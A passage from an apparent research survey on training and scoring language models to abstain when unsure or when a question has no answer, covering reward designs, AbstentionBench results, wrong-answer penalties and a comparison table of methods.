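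The optimistic version solved 20.9% of the problems when it answered all of them, and the careful version solved 17.8%. The careful version abstained on about 73% of the problems, and two-thirds of the answers it gave were right. This is a large improvement, although a model that answered only when its chance of success exceeded 80% would have been right more often. The new objective allows some answers that are unlikely to be right, which may partly explain the gap.

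All these problems have answers, so the model had learned to recognize problems beyond its ability. The researchers also tested it on 8,220 questions from AbstentionBench, of which 44.7% call for abstention. Its average F1 for abstaining rose from 0.472 with c = 0.2 to 0.677 with c = 0.8, compared with 0.590 for an instruction-trained model of the same size. This suggests that caution learned in mathematics carries over to other subjects. It is weaker evidence that the model recognizes which questions lack an answer, because a model that always abstained would score about 0.62 on the combined questions.

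The method does not separate the two reasons for abstaining, because the model gives the same reply to a problem that is too hard and to one that has no solution. Arora and colleagues acknowledge that AbstentionBench does not distinguish these cases either. The model's written reasoning mostly cites its own limits, such as a forgotten technique or a lack of time. On one problem about marbles, it derived an equation with no whole-number solution, put this down to a likely mistake in its own work and gave up. The problem did have a solution, so the mistake was indeed the model's. If the problem had been flawed, the same reasoning would have left the user unaware of the flaw.

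It is also unclear whether training the model is the best way to achieve this kind of caution. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues, 2026) compares reinforcement learning with a separate component that learns which of a model's answers to accept. On TriviaQA, the separate component accepted 30.9% of Qwen3-14B's answers, of which 14.5% were wrong, while a calibrated confidence threshold accepted 20.2%, of which 23.0% were wrong. The reinforcement-learning changes gave no consistent gains. This comparison, too, concerns errors on factual questions, and the paper describes reliable abstention across datasets as an unsolved problem.

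### Rewarding a model for saying what is missing

Training can reward a model for detecting missing answers if it includes unanswerable questions and gives credit for the right response to them. Success may still vary with the reason the answer is missing. *TIAR* (2026), another reinforcement-learning method for abstention, reports results for separate parts of AbstentionBench. Even where recall was 100% on questions whose answers nobody knows, it was only 46% to 47% on questions with false premises. The first set has only 46 questions, but the gap is large. A model can apparently learn to abstain on "How many planets have life on them?" and still give a year when asked when Sydney became Australia's capital.

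*Abstain-R1* (2026) rewards right answers to answerable questions. For unanswerable ones, it rewards both abstaining and correctly explaining what is missing. For example, if a problem includes a crew's 12 hours of work but omits its hourly output, the response must identify that omission to receive full reward. The resulting 3-billion-parameter model improved substantially on the model it was trained from and was competitive with the much larger DeepSeek-R1 on unanswerable questions. It still performed well on answerable ones.

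Of the training methods here, this one addresses existence uncertainty most directly, because the explanation shows whether the model has identified what is missing or is just being cautious. It applies to questions that are clear but lack information. *Ask, Condition or Abstain* (2026) extends the idea to ambiguous and contradictory problems, and ranks the acceptable responses. Asking for the missing fact is best, followed by giving an answer that states its condition ("If they made 5 kg an hour, the total is 60 kg"), and then abstaining. The method penalizes unsupported assumptions.

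Both methods need questions with known defects. Arora and colleagues need only a program that checks answers, which takes fewer resources, but its feedback cannot include the reason the model should have abstained.

### The argument from grading

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) argues that models keep guessing because most benchmarks reward it. A right answer usually earns 1 point, while a wrong answer and "I don't know" both earn 0. Suppose two models correctly answer the same 60 questions out of 100. On the other 40, Model A abstains, while Model B guesses and gets 4 right. Model B scores 64 and Model A scores 60, so developers who compete on such benchmarks have reason to prefer Model B.

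A penalty for wrong answers changes this. If a wrong answer costs k points, answering with a probability p of being right earns on average

p − k × (1 − p)

This is positive when p is above k / (k + 1). *Why RAGs Hallucinate* (2026) uses k = 4 to score systems that answer questions from a collection of documents, so the break-even confidence is 0.8. With this penalty, Model A still scores 60, but Model B scores 64 − 4 × 36 = −80.

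The same rule can serve as a training reward, as in *Honesty over Accuracy* (2025). According to *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026), one drawback is that each fixed penalty trains the model for only one threshold. A penalty of 1 sets the threshold at 0.5, so a developer who later wants 0.8 has to train another model. Arora and colleagues avoid this by training one model with several instructions. Their fallback reward of 0.8 has the same break-even point as a penalty of 4.

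The argument applies best to lack of knowledge. Kalai and colleagues asked the language model DeepSeek-V3 to give Kalai's birthday only if it was known, and got three different wrong dates in three attempts. The question has an answer, but the model had not learned it, so "I don't know" would have been the right reply. Their theory of how such errors arise also concerns facts like this. If 20% of the birthdays in the training data appear exactly once, they expect a model to invent at least 20% of birthdays after its initial training.

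The argument applies less well to questions with false premises. If a benchmark gives 0 points for every kind of abstention, a model scores no higher for objecting that Sydney was never the capital than for replying "I don't know". A benchmark could give a full point for the objection "It never did", 0 for "I don't know" and −k for naming a year, but it would need questions without answers and a grader that can tell these replies apart.

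A penalty also deters a wrong answer only if the model is unsure of that answer. If a model is 95% confident in 1901, answering has an expected score of 0.95 − 4 × 0.05 = 0.75 points, so even a model that maximizes its expected score will answer and lose 4 points. Penalties during training could lower this confidence if some of the training questions have false premises. Stating a penalty in the prompt may do little, since doubling it had hardly any effect in Kim and Jung's test.

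Kalai and colleagues argue that adding more specialized tests of hallucination will not help much while the leading benchmarks still reward guessing. The argument applies equally to missing answers, because a model that learns to detect false premises gains nothing on a benchmark where every question has an answer, and loses points whenever it rejects a sound question by mistake.

### Comparison of the methods

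| Method | Access needed | What it detects | Best evidence | Known failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | Several replies | Wavering between answers | AUROC of 0.70–0.77 for wrong answers in *Semantic Energy* | Scores 0 for an invented answer that never varies |
| Average logit of grouped replies | Several replies and their logits | Low logits, whatever the cause | AUROC of 0.59–0.67 where all replies agree, in *Semantic Energy* | Depends on a level that training leaves free |
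| Logits as evidence | One reply and its logits | Close candidates and low logits, combined in one score | AUROC of 0.70–0.80 on TruthfulQA, from Ma and colleagues | Much weaker with another grader; fails on distilled models |
| Logits from a substitute model | Text only, plus training of a small model | Replies that the small model finds implausible | Average AUROC of 0.73 for GPT-4, from Cui and colleagues | May not reflect the original model's uncertainty |
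| Adding "I don't know" | Two replies | Wavering between options | Composite risk down 10.8 points, from Vaithinathan Aravindan and Kejriwal | Keeps a wrong option that the model picks twice |
| Separate answer selector | The model's answers and training examples | Answers likely to be wrong | More answers and fewer errors on TriviaQA, from Terven and colleagues | Reliability across datasets unresolved |
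| Fine-tuning with null options | Model weights and lists with deleted answers | Missing options, though partly through a changed habit | Accuracy up from 28.5% to 57.7% when the null option is right, from Tam and colleagues | Accuracy down from 64.1% to 54.7% when it is wrong |
| Reward for falling back | Model weights and checkable tasks | A low chance of success, for any reason | AIME errors down from 79.1% to 8.9%, from Arora and colleagues | Same reply for a hard problem and an unsolvable one |
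| Reward for naming the gap | Model weights and questions with known gaps | Missing information | A 3-billion-parameter model competitive with DeepSeek-R1 on unanswerable questions, in *Abstain-R1* | Needs examples with labelled gaps |
| Penalty for wrong answers | Control of the grading | Low confidence | The break-even argument, from Kalai and colleagues | No deterrent to a confident invention |
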